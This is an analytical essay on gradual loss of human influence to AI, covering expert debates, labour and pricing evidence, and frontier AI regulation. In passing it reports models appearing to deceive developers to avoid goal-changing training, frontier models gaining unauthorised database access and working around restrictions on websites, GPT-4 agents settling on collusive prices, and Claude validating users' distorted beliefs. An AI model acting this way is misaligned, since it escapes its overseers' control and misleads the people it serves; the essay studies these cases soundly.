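A third participant described a war that could start even though every AI was trying to help its own side. Military leaders see that their AI systems are excellent at many tasks and wrongly conclude that the systems are also good at handling a crisis. The systems advise them to commit in advance to automatic retaliation. Two countries follow this advice, each country's commitment triggers the other's, and the fighting moves too fast for anyone to stop it. Shulman thought it implausible that AI powerful enough to run a war would be so bad at predicting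 one. So the scenario depends on systems with very uneven abilities and leaders who do not find out where the weaknesses are. The war would begin with a few armed forces deciding how to use AI, and a developer that had built an obedient model could do little about it.

### Owning the machines

The wages people lost would go to the owners of the machines, who are also people, and Davidson thinks these owners could stay rich by having their AI systems invest the money. Even if some AI systems were allowed to earn wages, companies could quickly build more computers and run more copies, so competition would drive those wages down towards the cost of running a system. A government could also tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. As long as people had most of the money, they would decide what kinds of culture were worth producing.

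Davidson concludes that everyone is unlikely to lose power together. It could happen even with alignment solved, but he guesses that it is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He calls his notes very rough and wrote them after a couple of days with the paper. A risk ten times smaller could still matter. If the other outcomes had a 20% chance, this one would have 2%.

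Davidson's argument gives most people little reason to be reassured. He thinks it quite plausible that markets, competition and cultural change could leave nearly everyone without influence while a small group of owners and officials kept theirs, even if nobody in that group set out to seize power. He considers this a problem of concentrated power rather than humanity losing control. But under either description, most citizens would no longer be able to affect their government, and AI that faithfully served its owners would not restore that influence.

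In a reply to Davidson's post, Kulveit doubted that ownership would protect even the owners for long. He argued that it is hard to buy a share of the whole economy while new kinds of company are replacing old ones. Property and taxes also depend on a state that enforces them, so people would depend on the state's support more than they do now. Davidson asked why this would be new, since property already depends entirely on the state. Another defender of the paper had a good answer: a worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If nobody could earn wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

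The same defender noted that in 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, though these companies were among the most likely to profit. A critic replied that the rules that barred them would shut out AI systems at least as firmly, so the rules could only move wealth from some people to others. The critic is right, but shutting out AI systems again protects humanity as a whole and not most of its members.

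Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but still missed most of the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. This is a good example of how established owners can be left behind, but the people who overtook the aristocrats were also human. For the parallel with AI to apply fully, AI systems or institutions would have to gain wealth that no person could direct. Duvenaud also expects some people to argue that the resources used to keep one human alive could support millions of more sympathetic virtual beings.

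Davidson suggests giving everyone a sum of money from taxes on AI, requiring them to invest it, and letting them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that did not depend on a new political decision every year, which would answer much of the worry about taxation. They would still need a state to protect their investments, and a government would have to set the scheme up while it still had a reason to care what its citizens wanted.

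### Whose intentions count

The two sides also mean different things by an aligned AI. Kulveit wrote that the convincing versions of his argument do not depend on misalignment in the usual sense. People could lose influence even if AIs did what their developers wanted and approved of, and handled conflicts between those wishes tolerably well. Everyone would be safe only if "aligned" meant something much more ambitious, such as acting on what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought.

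In Kulveit's view, AI systems running a company or ministry would serve the institution more than the people at its head. Even now, he argues, a leader often serves the organisation as much as it serves them. If a government's systems served the state, officials would approve decisions they had not made. If the systems served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship. A rule that only required developers to respect the owner's intentions would not help anyone choose between serving the state and serving the president.

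Kulveit uses the British tax authority as an example of power that survives only in name. It collects money for His Majesty, and centuries ago the king had a large say in what his officials collected and could spend it. Today he has very little say. One reader objected that English kings noticed they were losing power. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne after trying to defy Parliament. Later kings gave up their remaining powers partly because they knew what had happened to Charles and James. So the example supports Kulveit's claim that formal authority can outlast real power, but it is weak evidence that this can happen unnoticed.

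Davidson asked why officials would not see the problem coming and change the AI's instructions, and why a system loyal to the state would ignore the state's declared duty to protect its people. For Kulveit to be right, an institution would need to have aims that no one in charge of it shared, and to keep pursuing them after those people understood the mismatch. This may be easy to imagine for a large bureaucracy, but it is much harder for a company with one controlling owner.

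Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, and that refusing to could be a grave mistake. People are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and a well-aligned system might carry out their wishes better than they can. If an AI agent judges fairly who can afford a loan, applicants gain when the bank stops relying on tired or prejudiced staff. The case is strongest where people can measure the results and take back control of the decisions. It is weaker when people can no longer tell whether the system is well aligned, or when those who could take back control are not the people the decisions affect.

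### When everyone has a capable representative

One way to protect a loan applicant from the bank's agent is to give her her own AI. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such representatives, and Greenblatt thinks they could be so cheap and so good that people would keep roughly the share of wealth and influence they started with. Kulveit, in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), agrees that representatives would help but doubts they would be enough.

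Companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and could spend much more on them. Someone who sues a large corporation today faces better-paid lawyers, but those lawyers are still human, and a clever opponent can sometimes outwit them. Kulveit would bet on the best AI system a corporation can buy over a cheap personal one. Companies also work badly now because they divide their thinking among many people, who lose information and disagree. AI would remove much of this handicap, because a corporation could run many copies that shared everything they knew, while the systems of a million citizens would have a million different sets of instructions. Kulveit concludes that people would also need something like a state committed to giving its citizens power.

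A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* reduced the dispute to whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. He gave the example of neighbouring states in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, but they might also compete to be the first to make a threat they could not take back, or reject a complicated compromise for fear it would weaken their side later.

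He also imagined monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city. Some humans honestly represent the monkeys, but other people and companies pursue only their own growth and make money faster. They bid up the price of the land until even the monkeys with investments have to sell, and then the monkeys go broke paying rent. The story depends on some powerful humans in the city representing no monkeys. In reality, a company with human shareholders would represent at least a few people.

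There is little evidence either way. Kulveit's research group tried to study how AI systems of different strengths bargain with one another, but had to drop almost all of the work for lack of money. Davidson expects agreement to be fairly easy among the leaders of a few countries and companies, because they will deal with one another many times and can punish anyone who breaks a promise. But when he tried to make the best case against this view, he found real obstacles. One country's AI could verify another's only by inspecting its training data and code, and the second country might refuse for fear of leaking secrets. Leaders also reject deals that would benefit them when they believe the other side has done something unforgivable.

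Even if a few leaders could protect themselves in this way, citizens, small firms and consumers might not be able to. There are too many of them to negotiate one by one, so they usually act through laws, unions and elections.

An honest adviser also helps only people who want honest advice. Davidson describes a future in which developers know how to make truthful AI, but systems that flatter users sell better. The companies then start to believe their own products, and when disaster approaches, nobody hears a warning. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely, because employees would want the truth for themselves and customers can check many answers. A participant in another discussion of the paper pointed out that Hugo Chávez could have asked the world's best economists about price controls in Venezuela, and they would all have advised against them.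 AI advisers might not have changed his mind. Christiano's warning to the board therefore works only if the company has a truthful system, the directors ask it an awkward question, and they act on an answer that may cost them money.

### Protest, backlash and uneven adoption

These debates concentrate on owners, boards and governments, which Jedlička thinks leaves out most of society. He accuses both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh of technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He argues that the feedback loops in their scenarios only make things worse, while real societies also have feedback that slows change down. For example, when workers lose their jobs, voters get angry and politicians restrict the technology.

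People's beliefs about AI can matter as much as what AI does. When customers think a bank is about to fail, their withdrawals can make it fail, even if it was healthy. Similarly, people may blame AI for layoffs that had other causes, and vote accordingly. Jedlička thinks such effects could start well before AI can replace most workers. He calls it a "social singularity" when merely expecting very powerful AI changes society so much that people develop and use the technology differently.

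He sees early signs in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to spoil training data and union campaigns for limits on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than farm labourers were in the 1830s. But people whose jobs depend on the AI industry, and perhaps people who have grown attached to AI companions, could join AI's owners in defending it.

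Countries will also adopt AI at different speeds. Jedlička expects job protections and welfare systems to soften the shock in the European Union, and the Chinese Communist Party to keep tighter control over how AI spreads. These differences could prevent a worldwide loss of influence only if the slower countries stayed strong enough to make their own choices. Critch assumes that strict countries will instead copy the lax ones or become irrelevant. Jedlička does not refute this, and who is right probably depends on how large an economic and military lead the fastest countries gain.

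Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that the gradual scenarios might be accurate for a long time before any revolt interrupted them. His criticism gives good reason to doubt that the drift is inevitable. To show that it won't happen, he would have to argue that people will resist successfully while they still have bargaining power. Intent alignment doesn't settle whether they will, because obedient AI would help protesters to organise and the police to stop them.

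His argument also gives little reason to hope that society will correct itself without new rules, because a backlash slows a technology mostly by producing laws, union agreements and protected jobs. These bind the firms that use AI as well as those that build it.

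## What evidence is there that people are losing influence?

Accounts of gradual loss of control are mostly about the future, so no study can test them as a whole. But they also describe earlier steps, some of which should already be visible in payroll records, company routines and prices.

### What the theory predicts

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. If so, labour's share of income should fall as AI spreads. The fall should start in jobs where AI replaces workers, while jobs where AI assists workers should hold up. Inside firms, people should make fewer decisions themselves and have less influence over the decisions they approve. Governments should eventually pay less attention to citizens whose work they no longer need. Kulveit and colleagues also expect "anticipatory disinvestment", in which employers and workers stop investing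 in skills that a machine may soon replace, so some of the damage would appear before AI can do the job.

It would count against the theory if AI reached most firms while labour's share of income held steady or recovered, or if workers who lost jobs to AI found others at similar pay, as many did after earlier waves of automation. It would also count against the theory if the people who supervise AI systems often overruled them, or if governments in the most automated countries kept responding to their voters.

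Early evidence can't settle the matter. The theory allows for a long period in which people get richer while their influence shrinks, so rising living standards don't refute it. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) points out that the theory gives no probability or timetable. The theory's biggest steps require AI that can do most paid work, so a healthy labour market in 2026 is weak evidence about the 2040s. A poor labour market would support the theory only if AI had caused it.

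It also matters what people have lost, because they can lose income, authority at work or political influence without losing the others. A worker can lose income but keep her vote and her say at work, a well-paid manager can lose the power to make decisions, and a citizen with a good job can lose political influence.

### Workers' share of American income

In the third quarter of 2026, the wages and benefits of American employees came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total of all pay, profits, rents and other income in the economy. This puts 2026 on course to be the first year since 1929 in which employees get less than half, as Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) says it would be the first since records began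 in 1929, which is slightly wrong, because the share in 1929 itself was 49.5%, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*, a table from the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

This number and the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues quote differ mainly in how they treat people who work for themselves, so the gap between them doesn't show that workers have lost ten points. A plumber with her own business earns partly from her labour and partly from her van and tools, and statisticians have to decide how to divide her income. The 49.6% counts only the pay of employees, so it leaves her out. Employees' share has never reached 60% by this measure. The 60% comes from the Penn World Table, an academic database that counts part of her income as pay, and is reproduced in FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*.

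The way self-employment income is divided between labour and capital can change the measured labour share a good deal. *Labor's Share of Income Little Changed Since 1948*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, describes how the US Bureau of Labor Statistics used to credit more than four-fifths of this income to labour and switched to about half in 2001. The switch lowered the bureau's measure of labour's share without any change in what workers earned. The bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports a record low for the same measure.

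| Measure | Income of the self-employed | Earlier figure | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee compensation, share of gross domestic income | Not counted as pay | 58.4% (1970) | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics labour share | About half counted as pay since 2001 | 63.9% (first quarter of 2000) | 52.8% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Penn World Table, share of GDP | Part counted as pay | 62.8% (1950) | About 60%, as Kulveit and colleagues quote it |

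Most of the decline came before generative AI. Employees' share of gross domestic income peaked in 1970 and had fallen to 51.7% by 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. About three-quarters of the fall between 1970 and late 2026 had happened by then. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and globalisation, among other causes.

The latest drop is harder to dismiss. Fortune (2026) put employees' share at 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, which is 1.8 points lower than a year earlier. The annual series shows no one-year drop that large since 1946, although quarterly figures vary more and statisticians revise them. S&P Global (2026) describes the growth of AI as a leading contributor to the decline since the pandemic and quotes an economist who says the returns on new data centres go largely to shareholders.

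Even if AI lowered labor's share of income, it could have done so without replacing anyone. An investment boom can make chipmakers and cloud companies extremely profitable while every worker keeps her job at the same pay. The theory predicts a fall in the need for workers, but the national figure doesn't distinguish that from an investment boom. It also doesn't show that workers are poorer, since pay can grow while profits grow faster.

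In *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, an article for the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, Long (2026) objects that much of the rest has not gone to shareholders either. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68%. Rental income, which includes the rent homeowners save by living in their own homes, grew by 92%, and taxes on production and imports grew by 87%. Corporate profits after tax grew by 113%, but dividends and interest grew by only 52%, because companies reinvested most of the extra profit.

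This usefully corrects the idea that every dollar workers don't get goes to investors. Its last step is weaker, because profits that a company keeps still belong to its shareholders and usually make their shares worth more. Reinvested profits also don't weaken the case for gradual disempowerment, because companies spend them on machines and buildings without waiting for demand from households, although most of that spending probably still serves to sell things to households later.

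American employees receive a smaller share of income than they used to. This could eventually weaken them politically, but income share doesn't measure who makes decisions in companies or whom the government listens to.

### Young people looking for a first job

If AI is starting to replace people, the effect should be easier to see in particular jobs than in the whole economy. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for it in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and compared employment in each group by age.

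The study found no widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% after ChatGPT came out, and employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as that of their peers in less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same jobs show no comparable gap.

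Employers produced this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by firing them, and pay barely changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on what users ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to see whether it mattered how people used AI. Youth employment fell most in occupations where users handed whole tasks to the model. It didn't follow the same pattern where they mostly used the model to help with their own work. The theory predicts this difference. A shortage of entry-level jobs also looks like anticipatory disinvestment, since a firm that hires no junior staff will have no experienced staff later.

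The study itself lists good reasons for caution. The exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, but the end of the boom explains only part of their decline, because by November 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier position relative to other jobs, and they kept falling afterwards. Education is a bigger problem, because exposed jobs tend to need a degree. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. The smaller figure is closer to the truth if graduates are struggling because the pandemic disrupted their studies, but it is too low if they are struggling because AI is good at what colleges teach, since the adjustment then removes part of AI's effect.

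The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in the ADP records but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it could have been zero. The ADP clients in the sample are larger than typical American firms and employ more people in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ruled out some other explanations, including higher interest rates and a slump at technology companies, but they describe their results as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the decline.

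Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in November 2026. Young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations that AI hardly affects, which suggests a weak job market for all new workers. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, mentions other studies of the United States and Britain that found effects like the American ones.

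AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Those affected have lost income and a chance to learn. In the long run, this could also leave fewer people able to judge an AI system's work, which would reduce people's role in making decisions. Young people can still vote, and these studies don't examine whether politicians now care less about them.

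### From doing the work to supervising it

A firm can keep all its employees and still move decisions from people to machines. To see how this happens, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing for *Humans in the Loop*, a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Between 2023 and 2025, they interviewed the executives who introduced generative AI, the managers who oversaw it and the employees who used it, according to MIT Sloan.

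Across these companies, workers moved from doing tasks to supervising them. A customer service representative, for instance, might monitor a chatbot instead of talking to customers. Armstrong and Shah compare this to what happened when machinists began overseeing computer-controlled mills. Some of the new jobs are interesting and others consist of tedious checking.

One use of AI fits the theory especially closely. In what the report calls the "cafeteria problem", an employee has to consult experts from several departments before she can finish a product or document. Some companies have AI predict what those experts would say, based on their past work. This saves time, but a lawyer or engineer who once had a chance to object may never hear about the plan.

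However, Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs require. Some tools let novices do work that used to need experience, while others required at least as much expertise as before. Employers made very different choices with similar technology, and employees often decided for themselves how to use it. The most mature projects usually depended on advice and support from people who knew the work well. People still seem able to steer this process, although competition had had only three years to affect it.

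The study mostly covers large companies that agreed to take part, it has no comparison group, and Google helped pay for it. More importantly, a move into supervision could mean either more influence or less. A loan officer who used to decide ten cases a day and now checks a hundred has more influence if she changes the outcome whenever she sees a mistake, but almost none if she approves them all because she has thirty seconds for each. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to record how often supervisors overrule the system and what happens when they do. Interviews about job roles are a poor way to find that out.

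Counting finished work would not settle whether people are losing influence either. Suppose a software company tells its developers to double their output with AI. They propose twice as many code changes, and the share that the company later undoes does not rise.

That would be some good news about quality, but people only undo a change after noticing a fault, so the figure would miss faults that nobody has found yet. If reviewers have twice as many changes to read, they must spend twice as long reviewing, get help from machines or read less carefully. Developers can also easily inflate the number of proposed changes by splitting one large change into two small ones. The company's leaders would still decide whether to use AI, but its reviewers might have less control over each line of code.

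Weak review also matters for sudden loss of control, because an AI system working against its owner could more easily slip harmful code past an overloaded reviewer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in a position paper described by EconoTimes, argue that people who must keep approving an agent's actions may stop paying attention and may lose the skills they need to supervise it.

### People who let Claude decide

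Outside work, people also ask AI what to believe and what to do. *Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere, examined this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Two AI models screened the conversations without any person reading them. A small model first discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". It checked whether they could leave users with false beliefs, let Claude make moral judgements for them, or lead them to act against their own values. In one severe pattern, users described colleagues and relatives conspiring against them, and Claude told them they were right. In another, users asked Claude to write their entire messages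 to a romantic partner and sent what it wrote.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

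The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, where users had been misled or had done something they regretted. They found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users wrote that a message they had sent "wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

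The method has weaknesses. Claude models did the rating. More than 95% of their scores fell within one step of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-step scale. The study also can't show what users would have believed without AI. Someone who thinks the neighbours are spying on him may have thought so for years, and he might have found people online who agreed.

Two other findings fit the theory better than the low rates do. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk more often than to the average conversation, so a developer that trains its models to please users could make the problem worse without meaning to. This resembles Christiano's warning about measurable targets. The share of risky conversations also seems to have grown between late 2024 and late 2025. But that trend comes only from conversations that users submitted as feedback, and the mix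 of users who submit feedback may have changed.

These users lost some control over their own beliefs and decisions. People would lose influence over society only if the same thing happened to large numbers of voters or officials. The study also doesn't count losing a skill as disempowerment in itself, such as when a sailor forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. That is reasonable for a study of individuals, but assessing the wider theory requires knowing whether people could still do the work if they wanted it back.

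### Software that sets prices

The best-documented case of ordinary software shifting a whole market is the pricing software that became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, which involved no language model. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) used detailed records of pump prices to study its effects.

The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the pricing software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station adjusted its prices, by how much, and how fast it reacted to a rival. They then compared profit margins (the gap between the pump price and the cost of the fuel). Margins rose by about 9% on average at stations that appeared to have adopted the software, but only if they had competitors nearby. Where exactly two stations competed, margins didn't change if only one adopted it, but rose by 28% if both did.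 The pump price itself rose by a much smaller percentage, because most of it is fuel and tax.

The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had just been better at judging what drivers would pay, isolated stations and stations that adopted it alone should have gained too. The increase also took about a year to appear, which would fit with the programs gradually learning not to undercut rivals, since that only leads to a price war. The owners didn't have to agree on anything, and each had a good reason to buy the software.

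Another possible explanation is that stations bought the pricing software when they already expected higher margins. To address this, Assad and colleagues used decisions by each brand's headquarters, which affect whether a station gets the software but depend less on local conditions. This helps, but they still had to guess which stations had adopted the software. They also couldn't see inside the programs, so they could only infer from prices that the programs had learned to cooperate. For example, the same supplier might have sold two stations similar software that cut prices cautiously from the start.

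*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes an experiment in which two agents running on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, set prices for competing products in a simulated market over 300 rounds. Their instructions were to make a profit and didn't mention cooperating with the competitor. The agents soon charged more than they would have under normal competition. Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on prices, which were higher when the text stressed long-run profit and lower, though still above the competitive level, when it added that cheaper products sell more. The agents' written plans included avoiding price wars.

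In this experiment the researchers knew exactly what each agent had been told, which removes much of the doubt about the German data. But a market with two sellers and simulated customers is unusually favourable to high prices. Real customers can stop buying, and new competitors can enter. The experiment also used a particular model and set of instructions, so it shows that such pricing is possible, but not how common it is among firms that use AI.

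The petrol stations are the closest example so far of what Critch describes, a process that doesn't depend on any one company. Correcting a single station would have achieved little if its rival could find another partner, and the market could get worse without any manager wanting it to. But the money drivers lost went to other people, the stations' owners. The owners gave up many small decisions about prices but could still switch the software off. Governments also kept the power to act, and some American states have begun to restrict pricing algorithms.

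### What nobody has measured

The biggest gap in this evidence is that none of these studies tests whether a government has become less responsive because it needs its citizens' work less. The long fall in employees' share of income is a poor test, because the American government still depended on workers for most of its taxes and for its army. Its spending on pensions and health care grew during the same decades, but an ageing population explains much of that spending. A proper test would require a state that had stopped depending on workers because of AI, and no such state exists yet.

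There is also no good count of decisions that involve AI. Surveys ask firms whether they use AI, and a company that summarises meetings with a chatbot gives the same answer as one that lets an agent choose its suppliers. Kulveit and colleagues have proposed tracking how often AI takes part in major corporate decisions, but governments don't routinely collect such figures. Even those figures would be incomplete without data on how often people overrule the system.

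These studies also didn't check whether a firm could go back to having people do the work. A bank might say its staff can take over from the lending agent at any time, and be wrong because the experienced loan officers have left. The youth employment data make this a reasonable worry in some occupations, but to test it, someone would have to switch off the agent and see whether the remaining loan officers could do the job.

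## Why regulate only the most capable developers?

Most supporters of frontier-only regulation are concerned that an AI system might turn against the people who run it. They think this sudden loss of control would begin inside a few companies, often before any bank or ministry has used the system, so governments should concentrate their efforts on those companies. Evidence from payrolls and petrol stations has little bearing on this danger.

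### Danger that starts in training

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), an early statement of this case, gives several reasons for acting before a model reaches its users. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning during a model's development, or even after its release. It is hard to keep a released model from doing harm because users find ways around its safeguards. Once a model leaks or its developer publishes it, others can copy and modify it. The paper therefore proposes that governments set safety standards for developers, require them to register and report on their models, and perhaps license them.

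Their definition of a frontier model depends on what the model might be able to do. Toner and Fist, who summarised expert workshops from the summer of 2023, quote it as covering "highly capable foundation models" that could plausibly pose severe risks to public safety. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other products are built.) They note that this doesn't quite fit the word "frontier", since a model could remain dangerous long after better ones had appeared. Toner and Fist preferred to cover models at or near the limit of current abilities, where governments know least about what is coming.

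Ball and Ramakrishnan apply similar reasoning to deception, which they expect would arise during training if it arises at all. They cite experiments in which models appeared to deceive their developers to avoid training that would change their goals, but note that researchers disagree about whether models would do this outside the laboratory. A bank that uses the model could rarely detect such a tendency and might itself be deceived, so a law that made the bank responsible for preventing the deception would put the duty on the likely victim.

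In 2026 this was no longer limited to experiments. Frontier models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's AI law. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during its own evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. No ordinary customer was involved in these cases, so a rule for deployers would not have prevented them.

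They are good evidence that the tendency comes from the developer, but Claude also needed an internet connection to reach those websites. Here the developer provided the connection, though any customer could provide one once a product is on sale.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also traces the risk of losing control of a model to its developer. He writes that the risk depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well it can see what is happening inside the model, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in which rules pass. Toner and Fist warn that powerful companies may shape frontier rules to suit themselves, although here Amodei is arguing for more duties on his own company.

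Regulating only the most capable developers is more practical because there are few of them. Governments employ few people who understand frontier AI. If the United States had 100 such experts, it could assign at least ten to each of the five to ten companies that Ball and Ramakrishnan count at the frontier. The same experts would make almost no difference supervising the quarter of American businesses that use AI. Regulating only the frontier companies would also spare small companies new paperwork.

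The case for regulating only the most capable developers is weaker for gradual loss of control, but it still has some merit. The steps that would make the loss permanent require AI that can replace most workers, and a frontier developer will probably build it first. A law that slowed these developers down would give voters and governments more time to react, without imposing new duties on businesses such as banks. A law could also limit how much developers train their models on users' approval. But neither measure would restrict what a bank did with a capable, obedient model once it was on sale.

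### Whom the laws and proposals cover

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to publish the evidence. A developer with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish a general report on their models. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standard for these documents, so a company could probably comply with a rather weak plan if it described the plan honestly.

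Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, although legislators wrote it for companies like OpenAI. California had chosen the right company to regulate, but the law makes developers report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and a break-in that just exposes data causes neither. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 53 and the broader bill that the governor vetoed, called the omission a mistake.

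Two other states, New York and Illinois, have passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three as relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois requires an outside audit every year, which makes it harder for a company to publish a good plan and then ignore it.

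The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are models so capable or so widely used that a failure could affect the whole European market. The developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. But a developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, for instance because many businesses depend on it.

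The US government has intervened more forcefully, with fewer written rules. A June 2026 executive order let developers voluntarily show officials their top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not require licenses. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the administration regularly blocks releases and has not specified its criteria. Officials can therefore react quickly to a new danger, but developers cannot know in advance whether their models will be blocked.

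ARI would replace this with minimum safety standards and permanent government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Developers would report every quarter on how far AI had taken over their research. Officials could halt a dangerous project at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they went to court. These duties would also apply to models that a company uses only internally, which the 2026 incidents suggest pose some of the danger. A frontier-only law can therefore be very demanding for the few companies it covers.

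Amodei's plan would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies. It would also slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable. But Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems, along with systems that show certain "precursor" traits.

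| Law or proposal | Who is covered | What triggers coverage |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same compute and revenue thresholds, after amendments |
| Illinois act | Frontier developers | Developing a frontier model |
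| EU rules on systemic risk | Developers of general-purpose models | More than 10^25 operations, or a decision by the European Commission |
| US government practice in 2026 | Developers of the strongest models | No published criterion |
| ARI blueprint | A "handful" of developers | A model at or above 10^26 operations, and at least $100 million spent on training in the past year |
| Amodei's plan | Frontier developers | Work at the frontier, with a waiting period after a large jump in ability |
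| Sanders and Casar bill | Anyone developing advanced AI | Superintelligence or listed precursor traits for the ban |

### How well compute thresholds work

Most of these measures rely at least partly on a compute threshold, for good reasons. Toner and Fist explain that among models of the same type, those with more training compute are usually more capable. Compute is also fairly easy to measure and expensive, so a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. A company can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

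In October 2025, the main worry about California's threshold of 10^26 operations was that it would eventually cover too many models. In its guide *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick expected more models to cross the threshold over time as computing got cheaper.

A year later, the threshold turned out to cover too little. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations. These included models that had set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, and in many cases the models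 used "considerably less".

SB 53 may still cover Anthropic, because it applies to any developer that has trained even one model above the threshold, and a commenter on LessWrong guessed that Anthropic's largest models were above it. But according to the National Law Review, the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each new or substantially modified *frontier* model. SB 53 would therefore not have required a report for most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, though the company publishes reports on its models anyway.

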